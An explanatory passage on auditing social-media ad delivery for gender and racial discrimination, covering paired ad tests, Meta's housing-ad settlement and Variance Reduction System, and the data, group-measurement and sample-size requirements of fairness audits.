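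Facebook could have defended the lumberjack result by saying that more men are qualified for the work. US law lets employers advertise according to genuine job requirements, though it is unclear whether the relevant statute applies to platforms. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to rule out this defense. They paired jobs requiring similar qualifications at companies with different gender balances. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweler.

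The researchers ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021. In all nine Facebook tests, the ad from the company that employed more women reached an audience with a significantly higher share of women. On LinkedIn, the difference was significant in only one of nine tests, and it went in the opposite direction.

Imana and colleagues published the counts for some of the LinkedIn tests, which show how to decide whether a difference is significant:

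| | Domino's | Instacart |
|---|---|---|
| Views by men | 241 | 194 |
| Views by women | 233 | 232 |
| Total | 474 | 426 |
| Share of women | 49.2% | 54.5% |

The Instacart ad reached a higher share of women, by 5.3 percentage points. A z-test compares this gap with the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of women, n₁ and n₂ are the two totals, and p is the share of women in both audiences combined, 465 out of 900, or 51.7%. The bottom of the fraction is 3.3 percentage points, so z is 5.3/3.3, or about 1.6. The researchers required at least 1.96, a level that chance alone would exceed in either direction only 5% of the time, so by their standard this gap could easily be luck.

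But if the ads had received ten times as many views with the same shares, z would have been 5. In this test, any gap below about 6.5 points would have counted as no skew, so the result rules out only a large skew on LinkedIn. LinkedIn also hid the location of over 40% of the views of these two ads, and the researchers needed location to infer gender. On Facebook, which reports gender directly, the z-scores for the sales jobs were 11 or more. If each ad had received 3,000 views, a score of 11 would mean a gap of about 14 points.

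Facebook might also have blamed the employer's instructions for the gaps. In these tests, Imana and colleagues had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply, as a real employer probably would. They repeated the Facebook tests with an instruction to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine were still significant.

Even with the pairing, the skew could still have an innocent explanation. Women may be more interested than men in working for Instacart, perhaps because they know women who already do, and Facebook may have predicted this correctly. Imana and colleagues answer that the law makes an exception for qualifications but not for predicted interest. Their evidence shows that qualifications don't fully explain the skew, but whether it is unlawful depends on that reading of the law.

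### Ads for colleges

Showing people an ad more often can also harm them. In the United States, students at for-profit colleges tend to default on more loans and earn less afterward than students at comparable colleges. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at for-profit colleges, compared with 14% at public colleges. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested whether Meta's ad delivery would reproduce this racial difference. They paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also admitted most applicants and offered online degrees. They targeted both ads in each pair at equal numbers of Black and white voters from different areas of North Carolina, then swapped the areas and ran each test again.

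When the ads were similar and neutral, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. The gaps grew when the ads used pictures of students from the colleges' own ads. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, for example, the gap was 7 percentage points in one test with neutral ads and 11 in one with real pictures. The team also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. The difference was significant in two of these three pairs.

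In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the newest test of this kind, Imana, Shen and colleagues applied the paired method to Meta's Variance Reduction System by running the same ad with and without the system's correction. The tests ran from April 2023 to April 2024, after Meta had introduced the system to correct the delivery of housing ads and later job and credit ads. The system did not cover education ads.

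### Decisions in the Netherlands and France

Meta's correction applies in the United States, but the skew also appears elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, reproduced the basic finding for European users in 2020. Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, later advertised real vacancies from the job site Indeed on Facebook, using gender-neutral words and pictures. theHRDirector's *International NGO alleges Facebook is using discriminatory algorithms to promote job adverts* reports that the audience was 75% male for the pilot ads and 77% female for the psychologist ads. Global Witness found similar patterns in the Netherlands and France, and women's rights groups in both countries used the results to file complaints.

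On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users. A practice discriminates indirectly when it disadvantages one group without openly singling it out. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the Institute accepted that Global Witness's research established a presumption of discrimination. Under European equality law, the company must then rebut that presumption or justify the practice. This suits outside testing because the complainant has to show a skewed result but not explain how the software produced it.

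The Institute also held that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent the skew (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, CNN). In 2021, Facebook left such monitoring to its product teams. But the Institute's opinions are not legally binding, and Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

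Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch group that brought the complaint, gave more detail in an October 2026 interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. The tests had also shown some ads going more to certain age groups, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Bannor said Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender, among other data, to decide who sees which ad. This is the opposing side's account of what Meta said. If it is accurate, the hearing revealed some of the data the algorithm uses, which no test with purchased ads could have done.

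France's equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It recommended that Meta make its display of job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to say how. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). A version of the story carried by LexisNexis quotes a spokesperson: "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

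### What buying ads cannot reveal

A paired test shows that an ad's content changes who sees it, but not why. Facebook's software might use gender directly, or it might rely on past clicks or on browsing habits that differ between men and women. The test with transparent pictures came closest to identifying a cause, but it showed only that the software analyzes images, not how it uses the results.

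Outsiders also cannot apply Facebook's own definition of fairness, because advertisers never see the model's predictions. Accurate click predictions can pass Facebook's test and still send a job ad mostly to men, so an engineer using Fairness Flow could find no bias where an outsider measured a large skew. The outsider's measurement is more relevant to job access, because an accurate prediction about a woman doesn't help her if she never sees the vacancy.

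As in the Instagram research, random errors in inferring race make a real gap look smaller. Inferring race from location can also distort the results. When the 2024 education study used whole states instead of smaller areas, the audience for one for-profit college's ad was about 52% Black in one run and 70% in the reversed run. Comparing two ads in the same run removes much of this distortion, but the share for any single ad remains hard to interpret.

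These tests also don't directly measure bias in content moderation. Facebook gives advertisers a breakdown of who saw their ads, but doesn't give anyone a breakdown of whose posts it removed. An outsider could publish test posts and see which ones disappear, but that would mean deliberately posting bullying or hate speech, probably from fake accounts. The claims that Instagram disabled more Black users' accounts came from employees because only they had the data.

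### The NYU Ad Observatory

Paired tests are slow and fairly expensive. The 2021 job-ad study cost nearly $5,000 and took months to prepare, and an earlier study of political ads cost up to $13,000. The tests also cover only ads that the researchers buy themselves. To learn how Facebook delivers other advertisers' ads, researchers need to see the ads that real users see.

A team at New York University tried to do this with Ad Observer, a browser extension for volunteers. It copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. The team published data on political ads through its Ad Observatory website. In October 2020 Facebook told the team to stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the personal accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others connected with the project, which also cut off their access to Facebook's official ad archive.

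Facebook said the extension broke its rules against automated data collection and gathered information about people who had not consented. The company had reason to be careful, since the data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal also came from an academic's app. The researchers replied that the volunteers had consented, and that the other people whose information they collected were advertisers, whose names and ads were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found it respected users' privacy.

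Facebook also cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. Two days after the ban, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the commission's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the agreement did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. A Facebook spokesperson acknowledged to Wired that the agreement had not forced the company to suspend the accounts, but said the researchers had violated the privacy program Facebook set up to comply with it.

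## What happened when a court settlement made Meta correct its ad delivery?

Researchers had shown that Facebook's ad delivery was skewed, but only a government lawsuit made the company correct it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated on its own initiative and charged Facebook with housing discrimination in 2019. According to RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept of Justice reach settlement over discriminating housing ads*, the company chose to have the charge heard in federal court, and the housing department passed the case to the Justice Department. The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 with a settlement already agreed, and the court approved the settlement six days later.

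According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged that Meta's housing ads discriminated by race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. It objected to the targeting options Meta gave advertisers, the Special Ad Audiences tool, and the algorithms that chose who saw each ad. It said Meta used information about people's sex and race to predict which ads were relevant to them, so the people who saw a housing ad allegedly differed from those the advertiser had tried to reach.

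Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was trivial for the company but the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. The other terms mattered more. Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and stop offering housing advertisers any targeting option directly related to a protected characteristic. It also had to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the audience that saw a housing ad more closely resemble the audience eligible to see it.

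The settlement did not specify how closely the two audiences had to match. If Meta and the government had not agreed on targets, it would have expired around the end of 2022. They agreed in January 2023, extending the settlement to 27 June 2026. Meta launched the VRS for US housing ads on 9 January. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement as They Implement*, the settlement put Meta's ad targeting and delivery under court oversight for the first time.

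### How the correction works

An advertiser must tell Meta if an ad is for housing, a job or credit, and doing so turns on the VRS. Meta also looks for undeclared ads of these kinds and refuses to run them.

The system first sets a benchmark, which is the make-up of the *eligible audience*. This audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta measures its make-up by counting ad views rather than people. If 100 eligible women saw 300 ads each and 100 eligible men saw 500 each, women account for 30,000 of the 80,000 views. The benchmark is 37.5% women, although half of the people are women. Meta estimates the benchmark from a sample of the eligible audience, normally about 6,000 users.

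Once the ad is running, the VRS measures the *actual audience* in the same way, by counting *impressions*, the number of times the ad appears on someone's screen. Meta takes gender from users' profiles. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and zip code with census statistics to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability is above 50%, and adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

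If the two audiences differ, the VRS changes the advertiser's bids. In the job-ad example from the previous section, the ad was worth 3 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman, against 2 cents for a competing ad. If the VRS multiplied the bid for the woman by 2.5, the job ad would be worth 2.5 cents and she would see it. Halving the bid for the man would make the ad worth 1.5 cents, and he would see the competing ad.

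The part of the VRS that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap, but not the user's gender or race. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid would narrow the gap. Meta trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It can work only by using behavior that differs between groups. Similar indirect signals had kept Special Ad Audiences skewed after Facebook stopped using gender directly, but here they help correct the skew.

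### Measuring the gap

In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) named the agreed measure as the Earth Mover's Distance. The name comes from imagining two distributions as piles of earth and asking how much work it would take to turn one into the other. The full measure takes account of how far the earth has to move, but here every group counts as equally far from every other. The formula therefore simplifies to:

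variance = ½ × Σ |E − D|

For each group, E is its share of the benchmark and D is its share of the ad's impressions. Σ means adding up the differences for all groups. Halving the total avoids counting each impression twice, once for the group that gains it and once for the group that loses it. This "variance" is not the same as statistical variance.

Suppose the eligible audience is 50% women and the actual audience is 57% women. The shares of women and men each differ by 7 percentage points, so the variance is ½ × (7 + 7) = 7 points. That is within a 10-point limit but exceeds a 5-point one.

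For race, the groups are African American, Hispanic, white and other. A limit in percentage points is much looser for a small group than for a large one. For example, an apartment ad's eligible audience might be 10% Black. If Meta shows the ad to no Black users, replacing them with white users, the variance is 10 points and the ad still meets the 10-point limit.

The 5-point limit would catch this case, but Meta did not have to meet either limit for every ad. The targets specified *coverage*, the share of housing ads within each limit, and rose in three stages during 2023. The table shows the coverage that the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, verified for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, with the target in parentheses:

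| Period | Sex, within 10 points | Sex, within 5 points | Race, within 10 points | Race, within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Apr 2023 | 89.7% (82.6%) | 81.6% (73.2%) | 77.2% (72.2%) | 56.7% (54.3%) |
| May–Aug 2023 | 94.5% (87.2%) | 89.1% (79.1%) | 81.0% (76.1%) | 61.6% (57.5%) |
| Sep–Dec 2023 | 94.8% (91.7%) | 86.9% (84.5%) | 82.3% (81.0%) | 63.4% (61.0%) |
| Jan–Apr 2024 | 95.5% (91.7%) | 87.5% (84.5%) | 82.9% (81.0%) | 64.3% (61.0%) |
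| May–Aug 2024 | 95.1% (91.7%) | 89.0% (84.5%) | 85.5% (81.0%) | 68.8% (61.0%) |

The last row comes from the original October 2024 version of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which the firm updated that December. A second set of targets, mostly a little lower, covered all housing ads with at least 300 impressions. Meta also met those, sometimes narrowly. In late 2023, Guidehouse verified that 81.3% of these ads were within 10 points on race, against a target of 80.1%.

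Meta met every target in all five periods, but in the last period about one in seven of the larger ads exceeded the 10-point limit on race, and almost a third exceeded the 5-point limit. The tables do not show what coverage would have been without the VRS, so we cannot determine from them how much the system improved delivery.

### What Guidehouse could check

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sent the firm a table listing each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. The table showed the number of impressions for each group in the eligible and actual audiences, and Meta's calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly every time.

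The match shows only that Meta applied the formula correctly to its own data. If Meta had attributed some impressions to the wrong group, Guidehouse's calculation would have contained the same error. The settlement required Meta to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, but Guidehouse did not have data on individual users for the periods it reviewed. Guidehouse explained in its second report that, because of storage limits, the full eligible audience for an ad existed only briefly before Meta sampled it.

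To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse created a dataset of synthetic users and ads. Meta processed the data, and Guidehouse compared the results with its own calculations. In the first report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the privacy noise raised the average variance on race from 5.0% to 6.7% and lowered the share of ads within the 5-point limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. Meta's real results may therefore have been better than they looked. But the noise also made measurements of individual ads unreliable. For one synthetic ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data.

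Sampling had the opposite effect in the second report. On race, 39.2% of ads were within 5 points when Guidehouse used the whole synthetic audience, compared with 43.6% with Meta's samples. That 4.4-point difference is slightly larger than the margin by which Meta met the equivalent target for larger ads in that period. The result could therefore depend on details of measurement that Guidehouse could not check directly on real users. This does not show that Meta missed its target, because synthetic ads may behave differently from real ones. Guidehouse also considered the samples large enough and did not change its conclusion.

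The review uncovered some faults. While examining the synthetic results, Meta found that its sampling software was returning too few users. In data from late November and December 2023, about one sample in ten contained fewer than three quarters of the users Meta had requested. Meta replaced the software in January 2024. In the next report, Guidehouse found that Meta had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also tagged as job or credit ads. Meta still met the targets after Guidehouse put them back.

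Guidehouse treated a sample of 385 users as sufficient because a sample that size normally gives a group's share to within 5 percentage points. That is a loose standard for deciding whether a gap is smaller than 5 points, but most samples were much larger. A sample of 4,500 would reduce the error to about 1.5 points.

### Testing the VRS from outside

In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues ran their own test rather than rely on Meta's figures. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turned on the VRS, and once undeclared. Leaving real housing ads undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead. They expected the hair-product ad to reach mostly Black women and the golf ad mostly white men unless Meta corrected the delivery.

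As in earlier studies, the team built its audiences from North Carolina voter records and inferred race from location. Each audience list contained 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received an average of about 1,500 impressions. The team tested six ads separately for race and gender, three times each on different audiences, for a total of 36 pairs.

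The two ads in each pair went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Differences in competition from other advertisers could therefore affect a single comparison. Repeating each test three times reduces that risk but does not remove it.

The team also did not know Meta's benchmark for these audiences, so it used the average make-up of the audiences reached with the VRS on, which was 42% Black and 55% women. This is partly circular, because ads with the VRS on will tend to be close to their own average. Imana and colleagues found some independent support for the estimate, since differences in how often voters' details matched real accounts could explain the imbalance. The raw results show a large effect even without a benchmark. The hair-product ad's audience was about 60–65% Black with the VRS off and 43–44% Black with it on.

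Without the VRS, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 tests. The VRS brought it below 10% every time, and below 5% in 15 tests. The variance for gender was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the VRS. If real housing ads behave similarly, Meta could have met much of the gender target without changing anything. The evaluation is still good evidence that the VRS did what the settlement required.

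The VRS seems to have done much less for job and credit ads than for housing ads. The team ran the hair-product ad again, declaring it first as a job ad and then as a credit ad. Its audience was 55–60% Black, about 13 to 18 points above the estimated benchmark of 42% and much closer to the result with no correction than to the result for housing. Meta had extended the VRS to jobs and credit voluntarily, so the settlement's targets did not apply to them. The comparison is weaker evidence than the housing tests because it used only one kind of ad, but the pattern held for all three audiences.

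### Who paid for the correction?

Turning on the VRS reduced the number of different people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. Because the budget was fixed, these figures largely measure the same effect. If $20 reaches 902 people instead of 1,000, the cost per 1,000 rises from $20 to about $22. Meta does not tell advertisers how the VRS changes their bids or what that costs them.

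The correction can also narrow the gap without helping either group. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it when the VRS was on. Imana and colleagues call this *leveling down*: the gap shrinks because the group that saw the ad more often loses access, without the other group gaining any. The settlement did not prevent this. In the job-ad example, cutting the bid for the man would narrow the gap even if the woman never saw the ad.

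These costs come from small, one-day campaigns for products other than housing. The VRS took a few hours to have an effect, so the results might differ for an apartment ad that ran for a month.

The team tested whether a simpler method could avoid these costs. They split the $20 budget into four separate $5 campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the large majority of 36 comparisons with the VRS, this method reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. It was also easy to understand.

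Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could infer people's race, as it does for the VRS, and split advertisers' budgets by race on their behalf. But the settlement allowed Meta to use estimated race only for aggregate measurements, and splitting a budget by race requires assigning each user to a group. Meta would probably have needed different settlement terms to adopt this method. The experiment still shows that a correction does not have to reduce the number of people who see an ad.

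### Problems with the target itself

Imana and colleagues argue that the settlement was wrong to count impressions instead of people. If Meta shows an apartment ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, half of the impressions go to women. With a benchmark of 50%, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women saw the ad. They recommend measuring *reach*, the number of different people in each group who see an ad.

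Coverage has a similar weakness because it counts an ad with 1,000 impressions the same as one with a million. Meta could in principle correct only small campaigns and leave the largest ones skewed. To estimate the possible effect, the team examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The target for race allowed 19% of larger ads to miss the 10-point limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions. Housing ads may not follow the same pattern, and nobody has shown that Meta applied the VRS selectively. The team recommends separate targets for small and large campaigns, and asks the reviewer to check which ads miss the limits.

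*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), written for the nonprofit Upturn, turned this critique into minimum standards. Two members of the research team gave Ebadolahi feedback, so her paper is not independent confirmation of their results. She adds that the goal should not depend on the platform's past ad delivery. The settlement's benchmark does depend on it, because it gives more weight to people who have recently seen more ads. The weighting has a practical reason, since people who rarely use Facebook are harder to reach. But it means that an ad can have zero variance and still reach fewer women than men from an evenly divided audience.

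Ebadolahi also objects that the VRS does not cover disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender. The government had alleged discrimination based on seven characteristics, but it agreed to targets only for sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

### Meta's position

Meta's explanation for the skew differs from the government's. Meta said that even with neutral targeting, people's interests and activity could affect which groups saw an ad. It also pointed to competition between advertisers for different audiences, which outside researchers had also found to be a cause. By this explanation, an ad's audience could be skewed without Meta intending to treat anyone differently.

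In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights, presented the VRS as progress in a field with no settled approach to fairness. He wrote that the company could not wait for consensus before addressing potential discrimination in housing, jobs and credit. Meta extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023, which the settlement did not require, and announced a similar launch for housing and job ads in Canada. It later planned to add insurance and other financial products from January 2025. Meta also cited Guidehouse's reports as proof that the system met the agreed standards.

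That defense is correct but incomplete, and the outside tests support it for housing ads. Meta made its statements before the 2025 evaluation, and they do not cover the evaluation's findings on reach and cost. Meta had not published its targets for job and credit ads, so outsiders could not tell whether the weaker results there were a fault or intended.

### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. There appears to be no public announcement of whether it ended on schedule, whether the court extended it, or whether Meta still runs the VRS for housing, job or credit ads.

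The public record had become sparse well before then. The Justice Department's case summary, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. On the same schedule, Guidehouse would have reviewed five more full periods before oversight ended, but no later results appear to be public. In a December 2023 update on its own website, Meta promised to post the reports there "on an ongoing basis", but as of July 2026 it had not updated the page again. The page also had no notice that the VRS had ended, but because it was so out of date, the lack of a notice is poor evidence that the system was still running.

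If the settlement expired as planned, Meta no longer had to meet its targets for housing ads, though the Fair Housing Act still applied. The settlement never required Meta to use the VRS for job or credit ads. Outsiders could repeat the paired test, at $20 per ad, to check whether the housing correction still works. If declaring an ad as housing no longer changes who sees it, Meta has probably turned the correction off.

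## What data and access does a fairness audit need?

Guidehouse had a formula and a target, but not the user records behind Meta's figures. The researchers who bought ads could observe actual delivery without seeing the predictions behind it. What an audit can establish depends on its question, whether its data identify the right groups, how many cases it covers, and how much of the system's internal workings the auditor can examine.

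### Deciding what to measure

An auditor first has to name a harm and the people it might affect, or the test may compare the wrong groups. Bakalar and colleagues mention a toxicity classifier at Jigsaw, a Google unit, that flagged innocuous comments because they contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The fault could affect anyone who wrote about gay people or Muslims, so comparing gay authors with straight ones might have understated it. Jigsaw's researchers improved the classifier by training it on more neutral comments containing those words.

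Naming the harm also helps rule out remedies that make it worse. Bakalar and colleagues cite lending research that found equalizing false negative rates by race could predictably lower some Black borrowers' credit scores. A bank that measured only the gap in error rates would record the change as an improvement.

The auditor should then choose the measure, and the size of gap that counts as a problem, before seeing any results. This stops anyone from choosing a flattering number and protects the company from false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding at least one statistically significant gap in a system with no real gaps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

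The data should come from real use, because specially made test sets can leave out the slang and evasions that a deployed system processes every day. It should also include cases where the system did nothing. An auditor who examines only the posts Facebook removed will calculate a false negative rate of zero, because the system caught every violation in that sample.

Testing each model separately isn't enough either. Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento, whose work Imana and colleagues cite, showed that components can each be fair and still produce an unfair system. Suppose Facebook values a job ad at 2 cents for every user, and a competing cosmetics ad at 1 cent for men and 3 cents for women. The job ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, even though the predictions about the job ad are the same for both. Only a test of the whole system would reveal this, but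 it wouldn't show which part to change, so the auditor needs both kinds of test.

Finally, the auditor has to repeat the tests when the system changes. For example, the 2019 research on Instagram's proposed rules for disabling accounts could not show how the revised rules performed. Even when the system stays the same, people who want to evade moderation change their behavior. Bakalar and colleagues add that several earlier fairness fixes can together cause a new harm, which only continued monitoring would find.

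### Measuring race without a record of it

All of these tests require knowing who belongs to which group. Facebook could compare men with women using their profiles, but in 2021 it had no comparable record of race. Collecting that data posed a privacy problem, because a leaked or misused list of users' races could expose people to the discrimination it was meant to detect.

The lack of data left serious complaints unresolved. Black users said Facebook had removed their posts about racism as hate speech, and in September 2021 the company apologized after its software labeled a video of Black men as "primates". In November it announced a plan to measure race by combining surveys with estimates based on ZIP codes and last names, according to MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently*. Roy Austin, the vice president of civil rights, said the company could not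 tell whether it treated users differently by race until it collected such data. But the company's own researchers had tried to answer that question two years earlier and were told to stop.

For the Instagram survey mentioned earlier, Meta worked with Oasis Labs, a privacy technology company, and used *secure multiparty computation*. This method splits each answer among several organizations, which can calculate totals together without any of them seeing an individual's answer.

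In a simple version, a user's device records "Black" as 1 and any other answer as 0. It splits that value into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, so a 1 might become 17, −42 and 26, and sends one number to each of three organizations. Each organization adds up the numbers it holds for everyone whose account Instagram has disabled. The sum of the three totals is the number of Black respondents with disabled accounts. The protection fails if the organizations pool their numbers for one person, or if they publish a total for a group so small that it reveals someone's answer.

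People can also choose whether to answer a survey, and encryption can't fix that weakness. If Black users who had lost posts were less willing to tell Instagram their race, the survey would understate how often Black users lose posts.

Estimates cover people who don't answer. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the method Meta also used for the VRS, calculates them from census data:

P(race | surname, ZIP code) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(ZIP code | race)

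The first term on the right is the share of people with a given surname who belong to a racial group. The second is the share of that group that lives in the ZIP code. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results for all groups until they add up to 100%. The method assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

In a hypothetical example with two groups, 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. A ZIP code is home to 0.010% of the country's Black population and 0.002% of its white population. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.40 × 0.010 = 0.0040 for Black people and 0.60 × 0.002 = 0.0012 for white people. The first product is 77% of their sum, so a person with that surname in that ZIP code has an estimated 77% chance of being Black.

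In another ZIP code, which has 0.001% of the Black population and 0.004% of the white population, the same surname gives an estimate of 14%. Under the 50% cutoff that Meta used for the VRS, everyone there with that surname would count as white, although one in seven is Black. The method therefore tends to miss Black people who live in mostly white areas. It also depends on census tables of surnames by race, which many countries don't have, and it can't identify disability or sexual orientation.

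### How wrong guesses distort a gap

The Instagram example showed that random errors in guessing race shrink a real gap. How much depends on the error rate and the sizes of the groups. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and a moderation system wrongly removes posts from 30% of the users in group A and 20% of those in group B. An auditor guesses each user's group and is wrong 20% of the time in each direction, at random. The people whom the auditor places in group A are then 80% A and 20% B, and the reverse is true for group B:

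Measured rate for A = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%

Measured rate for B = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20% = 22%

If two groups are equal in size and a share e of each is misclassified at random as belonging to the other, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. For example, if 20% of each group is misclassified, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6.

The distortion is much worse for a minority. If group A makes up only 100 of every 1,000 users, the auditor correctly places 80 of them in group A but also adds 180 people from group B. Fewer than a third of the people placed in group A belong there. The 10-point gap then appears as only 2.8 points, and an auditor who overlooked this could declare a badly biased system fair.

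If the auditor knows the error rates, the correction is simple. In the example with equal groups, dividing 6 points by 0.6 gives the true 10. Surveys are useful even if few people answer, because comparing respondents' stated race with the estimates shows how often the estimates are wrong.

But the correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the harm. Suppose there are 1,000 Black users and 1,000 white users, and the system wrongly removes posts from 12% of the Black users and 10% of the white ones. The auditor mistakes 200 of the Black users for white and makes no other errors. The result depends on what happened to those 200 people:

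| | True rate | Measured rate if 30% of the 200 lost posts | Measured rate if none of the 200 lost posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black users | 12% | 7.5% | 15% |
| White users | 10% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Gap | 2 points | −5.8 points | 6.7 points |

In one case the system appears biased against white users, and in the other the gap is more than three times its true size. BISG could produce either error. Black users in mostly white areas might lose more posts because their neighbors report them more often, or fewer because they write in a style that the classifier handles well. An auditor therefore needs to know how many people are misclassified and whether they lose posts at a different rate than correctly classified users.

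### How many cases are enough?

Even with perfect group data, a small audit will miss small gaps. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 5% of harmless posts from one group and 6% from another. On a platform with billions of posts, that one-point difference could affect many people.

The z-test described earlier reports a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the gap that chance alone would typically produce. To detect the gap 80% of the time, which is the usual target for power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.8 in total. The number of harmless posts needed from each group is therefore:

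n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.06, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or about 8,150 posts per group. The auditor therefore needs reliable labels for more than 16,000 posts to make one comparison.

The number of posts needed rises quickly as the gap gets smaller. Detecting a difference between 5% and 5.5% takes about 31,200 harmless posts per group. Errors in identifying the groups also raise the number, because they shrink the measured gap. If 20% of users in each of two equal groups are misclassified at random, the one-point gap shrinks to 0.6 points, and the auditor needs about 22,600 posts per group instead of 8,150.

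False negatives are harder to study because violations are rare. Distinguishing a 20% miss rate from a 25% one requires about 1,090 violating posts per group. If 2% of posts are violations, a random sample would need about 54,500 posts from each group. Auditors can save work by sampling suspicious posts more heavily and weighting the results to correct for it, as Fairness Flow allows, but they still need some posts that the system classified as safe, because those include the violations it missed.

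A random sample is also inefficient for small groups. If a group writes 1% of harmless posts, the auditor would need to sample 815,000 harmless posts to get 8,150 from that group. Sampling the group separately solves this if the auditor can identify its members and they have written that many harmless posts.

Auditing overlapping identities requires more data. At 8,150 labeled harmless posts each, the 100 combinations of gender, age and language discussed earlier would need 815,000. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5% across 100 comparisons, an auditor can use a common correction and test each one at the 0.05% level, which raises the requirement to about 19,400 posts per combination. With 100 harmless posts from each, an auditor comparing two combinations could reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 17%, but not a much smaller one.

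Auditors should still test small groups. They can collect data over a longer period or look only for large gaps, and they should report the smallest gap the test could reliably have found.

### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor may only be able to use the system from outside, or may also have the company's records, the model itself, or both. Each kind of access answers different questions:

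| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries from outside | Submit inputs or buy ads, then record the results | Whether the tested cases produce different outcomes | The cause, and how the system treats other people's content |
| Logs and experiments | Study past decisions and compare randomly assigned versions of the system | Error rates in real use, and the effect of a change | Why the model gives the scores it does |
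| Model, training data and documents | Inspect and alter the model, check its labels, and read earlier tests | Likely causes, and what the company already knew | How the model affects users once it interacts with the rest of the system |

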